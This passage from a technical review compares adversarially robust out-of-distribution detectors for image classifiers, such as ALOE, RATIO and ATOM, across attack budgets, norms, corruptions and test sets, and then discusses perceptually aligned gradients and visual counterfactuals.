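| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.24% |

In the ATOM comparison, however, ACET reached only 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 94.4% for ordinary training. ACET's accuracy was almost the same in its original paper (91.6%, reported as an error of 8.44%), but the ordinary-training baseline was three points higher in the ATOM comparison.

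The outliers also changed, from smoothed noise to web photographs. Some of the photographs that Chen and colleagues used resemble or show CIFAR-10 classes, which makes it harder for the network to assign high confidence to those classes. Augustin and colleagues explain their results similarly. With photographs as outliers, their ACET network gained half a point on SVHN, whose house numbers look nothing like the photographs, and lost 2.1 points on CIFAR-10. Part of the CIFAR-10 loss may come from the smaller network they used for ACET.

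This explanation is incomplete because ACET lost only 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 with the same photographs. ATOM also trained on attacked photographs from that collection and lost nothing, but it has a reject class and skips the outliers most likely to show a known class.

An unlucky training run is another possible cause. The same ACET network also detected OOD images poorly, accepting 12.3% of clean ones, compared with 3.7% for plain outlier exposure. When Chen and colleagues switched from a DenseNet to a WideResNet, the two methods had nearly equal rates, at 3.2% and 3.0%. With only one run per setting, the three-point loss probably overstates the effect of attacking photographs during training.

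### Detecting clean OOD inputs

Adversarial training alone makes out-of-distribution detection worse on clean inputs. Adding outliers to adversarial training more than reverses this loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but detection is usually still worse than with plain outlier exposure. The table gives AUROC on clean inputs. The RATIO columns use a perturbation radius of 0.25 for the training images.

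| Training | CIFAR-10, ALOE tests | CIFAR-100, ALOE tests | CIFAR-10, RATIO tests | CIFAR-100, RATIO tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 71.9% | 94.2% | 84.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 87.7% | 96.5% | 91.9% |
| Adversarial, no outliers | 87.2% | 71.8% | 92.7% | 79.4% |
| Both sides attacked | 98.3% | 83.7% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

Switching from an ordinary classifier to ALOE or RATIO would improve detection of unattacked outliers, but switching from outlier exposure would reduce it slightly on CIFAR-10 and by four or five points on CIFAR-100. A larger radius around the training images lowers RATIO's accuracy but doesn't worsen its detection. With a radius of 0.5, RATIO's detection scores are 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 87.0% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than with 0.25.

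ATOM detects unattacked outliers better than outlier exposure does, with a clean AUROC of 99.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 98.8% and 88.1%. Mining and the reject class contribute to that lead, so it is fairer to compare ATOM with a version trained without the attack. That version scores 99.3% and 92.6%, so the attack makes practically no difference to clean detection here.

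Giving the attacked outliers more weight also did little harm on clean OOD images. When Chen and colleagues doubled the outlier weight λ from 1 to 2 on CIFAR-10, the share of clean OOD images accepted rose from 1.7% to 1.9%, while the share of attacked ones accepted fell from 20.6% to 14.0%. At λ = 5, the shares were 2.2% and 19.6%. At λ = 0.01, both were worse, at 4.3% and 51.1%.

#### The effect of the training recipe

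Detection on clean inputs also depends on training choices unrelated to outliers. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 networks, using eight OOD test sets. All the networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet that differed only in their training recipe, such as the data augmentation or adversarial training used. None had been optimised for OOD detection.

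The detectors' average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard recipe's 76.2%, then fell slightly. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Most of the low-accuracy networks were adversarially trained. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training reduces accuracy and compresses the gaps between logits. Smaller gaps lower confidence on familiar images, bringing it closer to confidence on OOD images.

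The decline at the high end is tiny on average but pronounced for some detectors, including ReAct and SCALE, which modify the network's internal activations before scoring. The rise at the low end is steep for detectors that use confidence and modest for some that measure distances between features. The match between network and detector explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, far more than the choice of either alone. ALOE and RATIO use confidence, so the table above may show a larger drop from adversarial training than a distance-based detector would. The study included no networks trained on outliers, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for ALOE and RATIO.

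The training recipe can greatly affect detection on clean inputs. In the RATIO experiments, two networks adversarially trained with a radius of 0.5 both reached 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the published one had a clean AUROC of 81.8% and the one that Augustin and colleagues trained had 88.9%. They attribute the difference to their more aggressive data augmentation. This seven-point gap is larger than any clean-detection gap between RATIO and outlier exposure in their CIFAR experiments.

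#### Calibration

Training on outliers can also make a network's confidence a less accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. Expected calibration error measures this by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Augustin and colleagues measured it after rescaling every network's logits to minimise it. On CIFAR-100, the error was 1.2% for ordinary training, 7.2% for outlier exposure and 2.0% for RATIO with the smaller radius. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 1.0%, 2.9% and 2.7%. Training with attacks therefore doesn't seem to worsen calibration more than plain outlier exposure does, and on CIFAR-100 it worsens it much less.

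### When the detector must also accept the image

Accuracy is measured on every familiar image, but in use the detector rejects some of them, so the classifier's labels for those images go unused. End-to-end accuracy counts an image as correct only if the detector accepts it and the label is right. By this measure, ATOM loses its lead over ordinary training on CIFAR-10, scoring 91.3% to ordinary training's 91.8%.

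The test set has 10,000 images, and both detectors reject 501 of them. The published percentages give the following counts:

- **Ordinary training** labels 9,439 images correctly, and 9,176 of these pass the detector. The detector has rejected 263 images with correct labels and 238 with wrong ones.
- **ATOM** labels 9,520 images correctly, and 9,133 of these pass. Its detector has rejected 387 images with correct labels and 114 with wrong ones.

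The ordinary network's detector uses confidence, which tends to be low where the classifier is wrong, so it catches 42% of the classifier's mistakes. ATOM's detector checks whether the image looks like an outlier. It catches only 24% of the mistakes, because a misclassified image, such as a badly lit cat that the classifier labels a dog, may not look like an outlier. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100, where the two methods have the same accuracy but ATOM is 1.2 points lower end to end.

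Krumpl and colleagues found the same difference among detectors on ImageNet. Confidence separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 84.8%, while GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 50.0%, no better than chance. But GRAM was much better at separating misclassified familiar images from OOD ones, scoring 89.7% against 67.7% for confidence. A detector that catches the classifier's mistakes does so partly by confusing hard familiar images with unfamiliar ones.

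End-to-end accuracy leaves out the images that the detector is there to reject. Suppose 1,000 OOD images arrive along with the 10,000 familiar ones, and the detectors accept them at the average rates measured in the ATOM experiments:

| Training | Familiar, accepted, right label | Familiar, accepted, wrong label | OOD accepted, clean | OOD accepted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,176 | 323 | 505 | 1,000 |
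| Outlier exposure | 9,186 | 313 | 37 | 999 |
| ATOM | 9,133 | 366 | 17 | 206 |

Without an attacker, outlier exposure is slightly better than ATOM. It gives 350 wrong answers in total, compared with ATOM's 383, and 53 more right ones. The accuracy figures don't show this difference. But if someone attacks all the OOD images, outlier exposure gives 1,312 wrong answers and ATOM gives 572.

ROWL's detector rejects only about 1% of familiar images, while the others reject 5%, so its end-to-end score on CIFAR-10, the highest at 93.2%, is misleading.

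### Familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions

All these accuracy figures come from test images much like the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that plain outlier exposure, with photographs from TIN-597 as the outliers, reduced accuracy on shifted images by over 10%.

The paper also reports that outlier exposure significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. This conflicts with the ATOM and RATIO comparisons, where outlier exposure was 0.4 and 0.3 points more accurate than ordinary training, respectively. Both used 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. The choice of outlier dataset or the weight on the outlier loss may explain the difference.

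Attacking the outliers during training could make the loss on shifted images worse. The attack moves each outlier towards inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, and training then lowers confidence there too, which enlarges the region of uncertainty around the known classes. But a network that relies less on fragile features might handle images from a new camera better. Training the same network with clean and with attacked outliers, then testing both versions on shifted images, would show which effect is larger.

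Accuracy alone would understate any harm, because an uncertain network can still rank the right class first, but a detector that uses confidence would reject the image. Whether rejection is a mistake depends on the application. The paper points out that a hospital usually wants a model to work on images from another hospital's scanner, not to flag them as unfamiliar, and argues that developers have to choose deliberately between these goals.

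### Training time

Chen and colleagues estimated these training times for a DenseNet on a single graphics card:

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 5 |
| ACET | 17 |
| ATOM | 21 |
| ROWL | 24 |

The inner attack takes most of the extra training time. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, about as much work as an ordinary training step on the same image. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure and ATOM both process 150,000 images per epoch, but ATOM's five-step attack on 50,000 of the outliers adds 250,000 pairs of forward and backward passes. Scoring 400,000 candidate outliers for mining adds more forward passes.

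RATIO takes 20 to 40 attack steps on every outlier, whereas ATOM takes five steps on half of them, so RATIO needs 8 to 16 times as many steps per outlier on average. RATIO also attacks the labelled images.

ATOM requires extra computation only during training. A trained ATOM network needs one forward pass per image, like an ordinary classifier, and its evaluation took four hours, the same as for the other networks in the table.

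### Lowering the accuracy cost

Training on attacked outliers can recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. It makes the classifier more robust, so RATIO can use half the radius that adversarial training uses around the training images and still match, or nearly match, its robustness. The table gives clean accuracy, and robust accuracy at an attack radius of 0.5 (3.5 for Restricted ImageNet).

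| Dataset | Adversarial, full radius: clean | Adversarial, full radius: robust | RATIO, half radius: clean | RATIO, half radius: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.6% | 43.2% | 74.4% | 42.4% |
| SVHN | 94.4% | 68.1% | 96.8% | 64.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 93.5% | 47.7% | 95.5% | 43.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the smaller radius raises clean accuracy by 2.7 points without reducing robustness. On CIFAR-100, it raises clean accuracy by 3.8 points and lowers robustness by less than one point. On the other two datasets, it raises accuracy by about two points but lowers robustness by three to five. The CIFAR-10 result holds only near the tested radius. When the attack radius doubles to 1.0, adversarial training is ahead again, with 38.2% against 34.2%.

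Developers can also leave some of the labelled images clean. Attacking only half of them recovered some accuracy but reduced robustness in earlier work that Augustin and colleagues cite. They also mention adding unlabelled data from the known classes, which gives the network more examples for learning patterns that survive an attack.

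## Attacks and outliers that training did not include

ALOE, RATIO and ATOM each train against PGD attacks with a fixed budget in a fixed norm, starting from images in one outlier collection. An attacker can use a larger budget, another norm, a more thorough search or other starting images. Each of these changes usually lowers robustness, but by very different amounts.

### Comparing budgets across norms

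An L-infinity budget of ε lets an attack change each of an image's d colour values by up to ε, so the L2 length of the whole change is at most ε√d.

| L-infinity budget | Greatest L2 length, 32 by 32 pixels | Greatest L2 length, 224 by 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |

For small images, RATIO uses radii of 0.25 or 0.5 around training images and 1.0 around outliers. Augustin and colleagues multiply these radii by seven for 224-by-224 photographs. The greatest lengths in the table also grow sevenfold, so RATIO's budgets per colour value are the same for both image sizes.

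An L2 ball around a small image contains every L-infinity perturbation of up to 2.3/255 if its radius is 0.5, and up to 4.6/255 if its radius is 1.0. RATIO's training therefore also covers small L-infinity attacks. ALOE and ATOM train with L-infinity budgets, so their training does not guard against L2 attacks that concentrate large changes in a few colour values. For example, an L2 attack of length 1.0 can change sixteen values by 64 brightness steps each, while an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows at most 8 steps per value.

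### Larger budgets

ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 falls from 91.3% to 75.5% when the budget grows from 1/255 to 4/255. Chen and colleagues attacked both in-distribution and OOD images, with ten PGD steps at every budget:

| Training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 25.1% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 66.7% | 56.0% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
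| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with clean outliers | 78.4% | 66.9% | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ALOE | 91.3% | 83.3% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| GTSRB, ALOE | 99.0% | 95.9% | 91.2% | 89.5% |

They don't say whether they retrained the networks for each budget, but the results suggest that they did. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a good attack should do at least as much damage to the same network. Yet ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rises by two points between 3/255 and 4/255, and the version with clean outliers gains almost five. Detectors trained without a budget, such as outlier exposure, get worse at every increase on both datasets. The number of PGD steps in ALOE's training also depends on the budget, which would be pointless if every network were trained at 1/255.

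If so, the table shows how ALOE performs when it is trained for the same attack used in testing. A network trained at 1/255 would probably score below 75.5% at 4/255. Even with matched training, a threshold that accepts 95% of attacked in-distribution images also accepts 82.5% of attacked OOD images on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and 16.1% on GTSRB.

The RATIO experiments test the same networks at two attack radii, but only on classification. When the radius doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, the accuracy of the RATIO network trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.5 falls from 73.3% to 44.1%. The accuracy of a network adversarially trained with the same radius falls from 70.4% to 38.2%. RATIO's lead therefore roughly doubles, as it does on CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet. This may be because RATIO already trains on perturbations of the larger size, although only around outliers.

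### The 2022 re-test of earlier defences

Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained and attacked earlier defences with a budget of 8/255, eight times the budget in ALOE's main experiments. Their results therefore show whether these methods still work when training and testing both use a large budget, but not what happens when an attack exceeds the training budget.

The table gives AUROC averaged over eight OOD test sets. Open-set adversarial defence (OSAD) combines adversarial training with denoising layers and a network that reconstructs the clean image from the attacked one. All the detectors use confidence except ATOM, which uses its reject class.

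| Defence | Attacked in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, in-distribution attacked | CIFAR-10, OOD attacked | CIFAR-10, both attacked | CIFAR-100, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | training images | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% | 8.5% |
| HAT | training images | 77.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% | 17.6% |
| OSAD | training images | 69.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 15.4% | 5.5% |
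| Adversarial training with clean outliers | training images | 78.0% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 28.5% | 15.7% |
| ALOE | training images and outliers | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% | 12.7% |
| ATOM | outliers | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% | 8.5% |

Every defence does worse than chance when the attack changes both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. This remains true with other scoring rules, where the best result is 41.5% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on CIFAR-100, both with HAT. Attacks that change only one kind of image are less damaging, and three of the six defences then stay above 50% on CIFAR-10. ATOM's performance collapses when an attacker changes the in-distribution images, which its training leaves clean.

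A score below 50% can still be better than no defence. An undefended vision transformer, a large pretrained image network, scored 97.5% on clean CIFAR-10 tests but 0.2% when the attack changed both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

The same networks do much better when the attack is half as large. With both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs attacked at 4/255, HAT reaches 63.3% on CIFAR-10 with its best scoring rule, and two other defences also pass 50%. The conclusion that earlier defences are worse than guessing therefore depends on the size of the attack as well as on attacking both kinds of input.

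The benefit of training on attacked outliers is also less certain in this table. ALOE and the version trained on clean outliers are nearly tied on CIFAR-10 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs are attacked, and the clean-outlier version is three points ahead on CIFAR-100. In the original ablation at 1/255, ALOE led by 13 and 7 points, respectively.

The two papers' results differ even at the same test budget. With both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs attacked at 4/255, ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 75.5% in the original paper and 37.3% in the re-test. Both used ten attack steps of 1/255, so a stronger search probably doesn't explain the gap. The re-test's ALOE network was already a poor detector without an attack, with an AUROC of 84.3%, compared with 98.3% for the original network trained at 1/255.

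Training at 8/255 may have reduced that clean performance somewhat. The training outliers may also have differed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues list food photographs, but they also say they trained the earlier methods according to the original guidelines, which for ALOE would mean using 80 Million Tiny Images. The test sets differ too. The re-test is good evidence that ALOE can fail at 8/255, but weaker evidence that attacking varied outliers is useless at that budget.

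### A different norm

RATIO's L2 training also protects the classifier against L-infinity attacks. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The larger training radius is 0.5 for small images and 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet, and the smaller is half that.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 12.7% | no usable network | 4.0% | 1.2% |
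| Adversarial training, smaller radius | 14.3% | 6.0% | 19.1% | 2.0% |
| RATIO, smaller radius | 29.2% | 12.4% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
| Adversarial training, larger radius | 30.6% | 13.7% | 27.6% | 10.6% |
| RATIO, larger radius | 37.7% | 18.5% | 28.2% | 17.6% |

RATIO beats adversarial training at both radii on every dataset. Attacking outliers helps most at the smaller radius, where it doubles accuracy on both CIFAR datasets. On SVHN, the gain at the larger radius is less than one point. The Restricted ImageNet figures are all multiples of 1/512, so they probably come from 512 test images and have a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. RATIO's seven-point lead at the larger radius is too large to be sampling noise.

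This test changes the size of the attack as well as its shape, because an 8/255 perturbation can be 3.5 times as long as the larger training radius. Training directly on L-infinity attacks still works better. Lee and colleagues' networks, adversarially trained at about 8/255 without outliers, correctly classified 48.3% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, although their architecture and training schedule were different.

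It is less clear whether detection carries over between norms. Augustin and colleagues measured detection only under L2 attacks, while the ALOE and ATOM experiments used L-infinity attacks throughout. Based on the covering argument above, an L2-trained detector seems more likely to withstand L-infinity attacks than an L-infinity-trained detector is to withstand L2 attacks, but these experiments don't test this.

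### A stronger search

More computation makes an attack stronger without changing the budget. In the main ATOM experiments, PGD takes 40 steps from one random starting point. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on the OOD images with 100 steps and five starting points, keeping the budget at 8/255. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR.

| In-distribution set | ACET, 40 steps | ACET, 100 steps, five starts | ATOM, 40 steps | ATOM, 100 steps, five starts |
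|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 29.3% | 33.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.5% | 76.7% | 20.6% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 87.1% | 38.7% | 45.1% |

Under the stronger attack, ATOM's AUROC falls by five to six points on the CIFAR datasets, to 83.8% and 82.3%. ATOM still leads ACET, but the drop shows that the standard attack missed some successful perturbations. The stronger attack may have missed others, since it follows the gradient of the same loss. When Meinke and colleagues varied the starting points and added a gradient-free search, ACET's CIFAR-100 network lost almost all its robustness, even against much smaller perturbations. ATOM's scores are therefore best read as upper limits.

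The 2022 re-test used 100 attack steps against ATOM and its own method, ATD, but only ten against the other defences in the table. The weaker attack favours those defences, so it can't explain their poor results. Using up to 100 steps made little further difference for HAT and OSAD. ATD's score settled after about 50 steps.

Even a thorough attack can make a detector seem more robust than it is if it targets the classifier instead. The original OSAD evaluation attacked the classifier and then measured detection. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 and compared it with an attack on the detector itself, changing only the in-distribution images in both cases. The attack on the classifier cut classification accuracy to 41.9% but lowered detection AUROC only from 82.7% to 81.3%. The attack on the detector lowered AUROC to 54.4%.

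### Corrupted images

ATOM also improves detection of corrupted images, such as blurred, noisy or foggy ones, although its training includes no such corruptions. Chen and colleagues make 75 versions of each OOD test image by applying 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, then keep the version with the lowest reject probability. The attacker needs only the detector's outputs for this, not its gradients. A combined attack then runs PGD on that version with a budget of 8/255.

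| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, corrupted and attacked | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 56.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ACET | 66.9% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| ATOM without mining | 42.3% | 65.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| ATOM without the inner attack | 30.6% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| ATOM | 25.3% | 38.9% | 93.2% | 93.4% |

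These are again FPRs at 95% TPR. Chen and colleagues describe ATOM's result as surprisingly good generalisation to unseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, most of it seems to come from mining, since removing mining raises the FPR on corrupted images by 17 points, while removing the inner attack raises it by only five. The inner attack matters far more when PGD is applied after the corruption.

On CIFAR-100, the detector accepted at least one of the 75 corrupted versions of 93.2% of images. The share of all corrupted versions it accepted could be much lower. If each version had an independent 3.5% chance of being accepted, about 93% of images would have at least one accepted version. Versions of the same image tend to be accepted or rejected together, so the true average must be higher than 3.5%, but it could still be far below 93%. The 93.2% is relevant to an attacker who can choose the corruption,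 but not to a foggy camera, which applies only one.

Corruptions and perturbations can be much more damaging together than separately. With SVHN as the in-distribution set, ATOM accepts 7.0% of attacked OOD images and 5.5% of corrupted ones, but 96.3% of images that are both. A likely reason is that training with the inner attack lowers confidence only within 8/255 of the training outliers. A heavily blurred or foggy image lies far outside those regions. The detector may still reject it, but with too little margin to withstand a further perturbation. This weakness depends on the training outliers, since the 96.3% drops to 7.3% when cropped ImageNet replaces Tiny Images.

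### Other out-of-distribution images

ATOM's CIFAR-10 detector performs worst on attacked images from resized LSUN and iSUN, but its results on clean images don't predict this. Before the attack, it accepts only 0.4% of resized LSUN scenes as in-distribution, compared with 6.3% of Places365 scenes, which the attack hardly affects.

The table gives ATOM's AUROC for each OOD test set. The SVHN figures for CIFAR-10 follow from the published averages.

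| OOD test set | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 99.5% | 96.8% | 99.5% | 96.3% | 87.7% | 96.3% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.3% | 96.6% | 71.8% | 96.9% | 71.5% | 87.4% |
| iSUN | 99.3% | 96.8% | 68.4% | 96.6% | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| Textures | 99.5% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 90.3% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
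| Places365 | 97.9% | 93.4% | 97.8% | 84.5% | 63.4% | 82.5% |
| SVHN | 99.6% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 93.7% | 70.9% | 93.7% |

The attack on the CIFAR-100 network had no measurable effect on SVHN, where the FPR is 37.78% and the AUROC 93.68% both with and without it. Forty gradient steps on each of 10,000 images should change at least a few rankings, so the gradient may have been zero, leaving PGD near its starting points. Other changes to these images do affect the detector, which accepts 99.5% of them under the most damaging corruption. The near-constant scores on cropped LSUN are also somewhat suspect, because PGD may have failed there too.

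A test set that is hard for one detector may be easy for another. In the 2022 re-test, when the attack changed both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, ALOE's CIFAR-10 network scored 51.6% on LSUN and 50.4% on iSUN, but at most 22.8% on each of the other six sets. How the training outliers relate to the test images probably matters more than any property of the test images alone.

#### Near OOD inputs

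Attacked images that resemble the training classes are consistently difficult to detect. When an attack with an L2 radius of 1.0 changes only the OOD images, RATIO's CIFAR-10 detector, trained with the smaller radius, has an AUROC of 89.1% on LSUN classrooms but 73.0% on CIFAR-100. That 73.0% is still much higher than the 48.5% for adversarial training with the larger radius and no outliers, and the 2.7% for outlier exposure.

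On clean near OOD inputs, RATIO offers little or no benefit. Its CIFAR-10 detector scores 91.6% on CIFAR-100 images, the same as ordinary training. Its CIFAR-100 detector scores 73.2% on CIFAR-10 images, eight points below ordinary training. RATIO's average improvement in clean detection therefore comes from easier test sets.

The re-test found the same difficulty at 8/255. When the attack changed both the in-distribution and OOD images, ALOE scored 17.0% at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and 3.0% with the datasets swapped and a distance-based score. HAT scored 36.8% on the first task with its best scoring rule, close to ATD's 38.0%. ATD's large average lead over HAT therefore almost disappears when the OOD images are close to the training classes.

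Easy test sets can also inflate the scores of a method that uses no outliers, such as HAT. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images attacked, HAT scores 94.3% on handwritten digits but 16.1% on TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. An average over such sets depends heavily on which ones the researchers choose.

### Larger images

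RATIO detects outliers better on 224-by-224 photographs than on CIFAR-10. With Restricted ImageNet as the in-distribution set, Augustin and colleagues tested on photographs of flowers, food, aircraft and cars, attacking them within an L2 radius of 7.0. The attacks lower the average AUROC over these four sets from 97.6% to 92.7% for RATIO with the smaller radius. Under attack, the average is 89.4% for ACET, 37.9% for adversarial training with the larger radius, and 1.8% for outlier exposure.

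These scores don't show that adversarial outlier exposure works better on larger images in general. The nine in-distribution classes are all broad groups of animals, so the test photographs of flowers, food, aircraft and cars are far OOD inputs. Those photographs come from other datasets, but the training outliers came from the remaining ImageNet classes, which include the same kinds of subjects.

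Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a harder test with TinyImageNet as the in-distribution set and an attack budget of 4/255. ALOE's AUROC was 57.5% on clean inputs, 8.0% when the attack changed only the OOD images, and 0.5% when it changed both the in-distribution and OOD images. When both were attacked, adversarial training without outliers scored 12.7%, HAT scored 30.9% with its best scoring rule, and ATD scored 63.5%. They note that robust classification is also unsolved at this scale, with accuracy below 20% on TinyImageNet images attacked at 8/255.

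More recent results on ImageNet also vary widely. RODEO's AUROC under attack was 73.5% on ImageNet-30 in its own paper, but below 20% when Mirzaei and Mathis tested it on ImageNet. The second test doubled the perturbation budget to 4/255 but also used different in-distribution data and OOD images, so the budget alone may not explain the drop.

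## What the gradients show: class features and visual counterfactuals

Attacks within the usual budgets leave an image looking the same to a person. With a much larger budget, the result depends on the network. According to *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019), raising the score of a class in an ordinary network usually produces a grainy version of the original image, while doing so in an adversarially trained network produces an image that strongly resembles the class.

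The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels is the direction in which small changes raise the score fastest. Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned when following them adds features that people associate with the class, such as antlers for a deer. Kaur and colleagues also found aligned gradients in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of an image. The effect therefore isn't specific to training on PGD attacks.

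### Why robustness would produce class features

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, assume that realistic images lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has colour values. Moving along this surface turns one realistic image into another, for example by lengthening a cat's ears. Moving off it adds something more like static. At any image, the gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it:

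$$\|\nabla f\|^2=\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2+\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

The gradient's squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of two parts, one along the surface of realistic images and one perpendicular to it. For small random noise, the perpendicular part's share of this sum equals the share of the network's sensitivity that comes from off-surface noise. Suppose the part along the surface has length 3 and the perpendicular part has length 4. The perpendicular share is then 16/25, or 64%, and following the gradient mostly adds static. If training shrinks the perpendicular part to length 1, its share falls to 1/10, or 10%, and following the gradient mostly produces another realistic image.

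Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss preserves the part of the gradient along the surface where real photographs lie. Their reasoning is that the output has to change between a cat and a dog, and photographs of both lie on that surface. Nothing rewards sensitivity to random noise off the surface, so robust training shrinks that part of the gradient more.

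They have no proof of this for deep networks, but their measurements support it. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with increasing weight on robustness. Sensitivity to off-surface noise fell first, while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. With still more weight on robustness, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

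The team also measured alignment, which earlier work had judged by eye. They used a diffusion model to estimate the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class, then compared this direction with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a similarity measure that tracks human judgement well. Similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined, so more robustness doesn't always give more recognisable features.

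A realistic change to an image, such as a different background, could still be irrelevant to the class. In theory, the gradients of the best possible classifier involve only the parts of an image that carry information about the class. To test whether robust networks come close to this, the team added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. Noise on the letter affected an ordinary network less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was much larger in a robust network.

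### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse. They trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. For every class t, they added this penalty to the classification loss:

$$1-\cos\bigl(\nabla_x f_t(x),\;g_t(x)\bigr)$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is a direction that should make the image look more like class t. A simple choice points from the image towards the average training image of the class. A better choice is a diffusion model's estimate for class t minus its estimate for images in general. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, with AutoAttack as the attack.

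| Training | Clean | L2 attack, 0.5 | L-infinity attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients aligned with class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients aligned with a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Alignment gives substantial robustness, but it reduces clean accuracy more than adversarial training does. It is more robust to larger L2 attacks. At a radius of 1.0, the network aligned with a diffusion model scored 30.4%, compared with 25.3% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, alignment beat adversarial training by about 20 points on both clean and attacked images.

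These results don't establish that aligned gradients always imply robustness. The penalty constrains the gradient of every class at every training image, which may smooth the network in ways that improve robustness whether or not the gradients are aligned. Ganz and colleagues found that a larger penalty weight improved both alignment and robustness, but the weight also changes the smoothing, so either alignment or smoothing could explain the added robustness.

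### Visual counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for the classifier to decide otherwise. Augustin and colleagues define a visual counterfactual of an image x, for a target class t and a budget ε, as

$$x^{(t)}=\underset{z\in[0,1]^d,\;\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\;p_t(z)$$

The visual counterfactual for class t is the image within the perturbation budget to which the classifier gives the highest probability of class t. The search is the same as for a targeted attack, so whether the result shows a new object or just noise depends on the network. Finding the exact maximum is intractable in general, so it is approximated with 500 steps of a PGD variant.

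Their main CIFAR-10 example is a photograph of a dog that every network in the comparison misclassifies. For each network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Record the probabilities of "dog" and of the wrong class that the network prefers.
2. Find the image within an L2 radius of 0.5 that has the highest probability of "dog".
3. Repeat the search with larger radii, up to 3, which is enough to change every colour value by about 14 steps out of 255.
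4. Do the same for the wrong class, to see what would make the network more confident in its mistake.

With the robust networks, features of the target class become clearer in the image as the radius grows. On CIFAR-10, these often include large eyes for cats and dogs, pointed ears for cats, and wheels for cars and trucks. An ordinary network becomes very confident in either class almost immediately, even though the image gains only fine-grained noise.

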